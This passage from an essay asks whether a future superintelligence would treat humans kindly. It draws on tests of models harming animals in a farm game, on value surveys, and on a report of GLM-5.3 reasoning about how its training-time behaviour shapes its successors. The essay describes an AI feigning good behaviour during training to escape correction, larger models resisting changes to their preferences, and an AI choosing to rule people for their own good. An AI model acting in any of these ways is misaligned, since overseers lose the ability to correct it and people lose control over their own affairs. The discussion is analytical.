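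The reminder's effect was also easy to undo. Four extra lines about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%. When going around took 8 units instead of 1, Sonnet 5's share rose from 17% to 39%, though GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of the animals. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals belong to somebody.

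The results suggest that an AI can know what a kind person would do but do it only when something prompts it to think about kindness. The test was a game, and many people would harm a cartoon pig to win one, although the instructions told the models to act as though the shift were real. Companies also train their models much harder to avoid harming people than to avoid harming pigs, so a model that ignored the pig might well stop for a farmer.

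### From these models to a superintelligence

Most of the models in these studies are already out of date, and none could take over the world. To say anything about a superintelligence, we have to guess which of their behaviors would persist in it.

Some trends are encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' answers to moral dilemmas get steadily closer to people's preferences as the models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models also tended to disfavor outcomes that would give them power by force. But both trends concern models' answers, and in the farm game the more capable models weren't reliably kinder.

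Companies can also choose which human values to pass on to their models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models show much less variety in their values than human populations do, and that the models reflect their makers' policies. A company could therefore try to pass on the kindness in human writing without the conquest. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that such choices will strongly influence later and more powerful models, even though OpenAI says its rules for model behaviour are meant for at most the next three months. If that is right, rules written for a chatbot might partly shape a superintelligence's attitude to humans.

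*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes much further and claims that any superintelligence descended from language models will have the deep structure of human values built in. The farm game makes that hard to believe. Six models trained on human literature went from sparing most animals to killing most of them when two or three lines about morality were removed from their instructions. A superintelligence would presumably write its own instructions, and we don't know whether it would include such lines.

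Even an AI that began with some kindness might lose it through further reflection. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects the idea of kindness to break down as an AI examines it more closely. The AI might decide, for example, that creating improved humans would be kinder than looking after the existing ones. Another commenter replied that an AI with any kindness at all would foresee this and steer its own development to stay kind. Habryka answered that each step in that development could seem reasonable to the AI and still horrify us.

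There is already slight evidence that models can think about how they will change. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes behaviour noticed in records of routine tests at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that its developers might train on what it was doing, so misbehaving now might make it more likely to misbehave in future. It sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be when deciding how to act. Nobody had asked it to, and the tests didn't mention training.

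In these cases the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A kind AI could keep itself kind in this way, as Habryka's critic hoped. But an AI with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout its training, so that nobody corrected it, and then pursue those goals. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed as the model tried to work out what would earn it a reward. They don't report how often the model reasons this way, and its reasoning doesn't show that it succeeded in influencing its successors.

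In a related survey finding, Mazeika and colleagues had reported that larger models were less likely to accept changes to their preferences. If AI does start to hold on to its values as it becomes more capable, the values it has at that point matter a great deal.

### Help, rule or leave alone

Even if all this goes well and a superintelligence ends up with the values of a thoughtful and decent person, it might not leave us alone, because decent people often step in to help others. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, the two men who pass by without helping behave badly. Even in *Star Trek*, where Cocks found his rule against interference, captains often break the rule because keeping it would mean letting people die. Companies also train AI to be helpful. An AI with these values and this training would be unlikely to let children die of malaria so that we could work out a cure for ourselves.

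An AI might also decide to rule us for our own good. In a debate at Valladolid in 1550, the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the conquest of the Americas partly by arguing that it saved innocent people from human sacrifice. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas replied that the wars killed far more people than the sacrifices had. AI systems learn from texts that contain both arguments. The dislike of force that Mazeika and colleagues found suggests that larger models mostly side with Las Casas, at least in their answers to questions.

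Christiano hoped that a kind AI would ask us what we wanted. India can't safely ask the Sentinelese, but an AI could ask nearly everyone on Earth within a day. Most people would probably want the malaria cure and a say in whatever came after it. The AI would be coexisting with them if it gave them both, but preserving them on its own terms if it gave them only the cure.

Some people would want nothing to do with AI. A kind superintelligence could set aside land for them and keep everyone else off it, including other AIs, as India does for the Sentinelese. Only they would live in anything like Ball's zoo, and they would do so at their own request.
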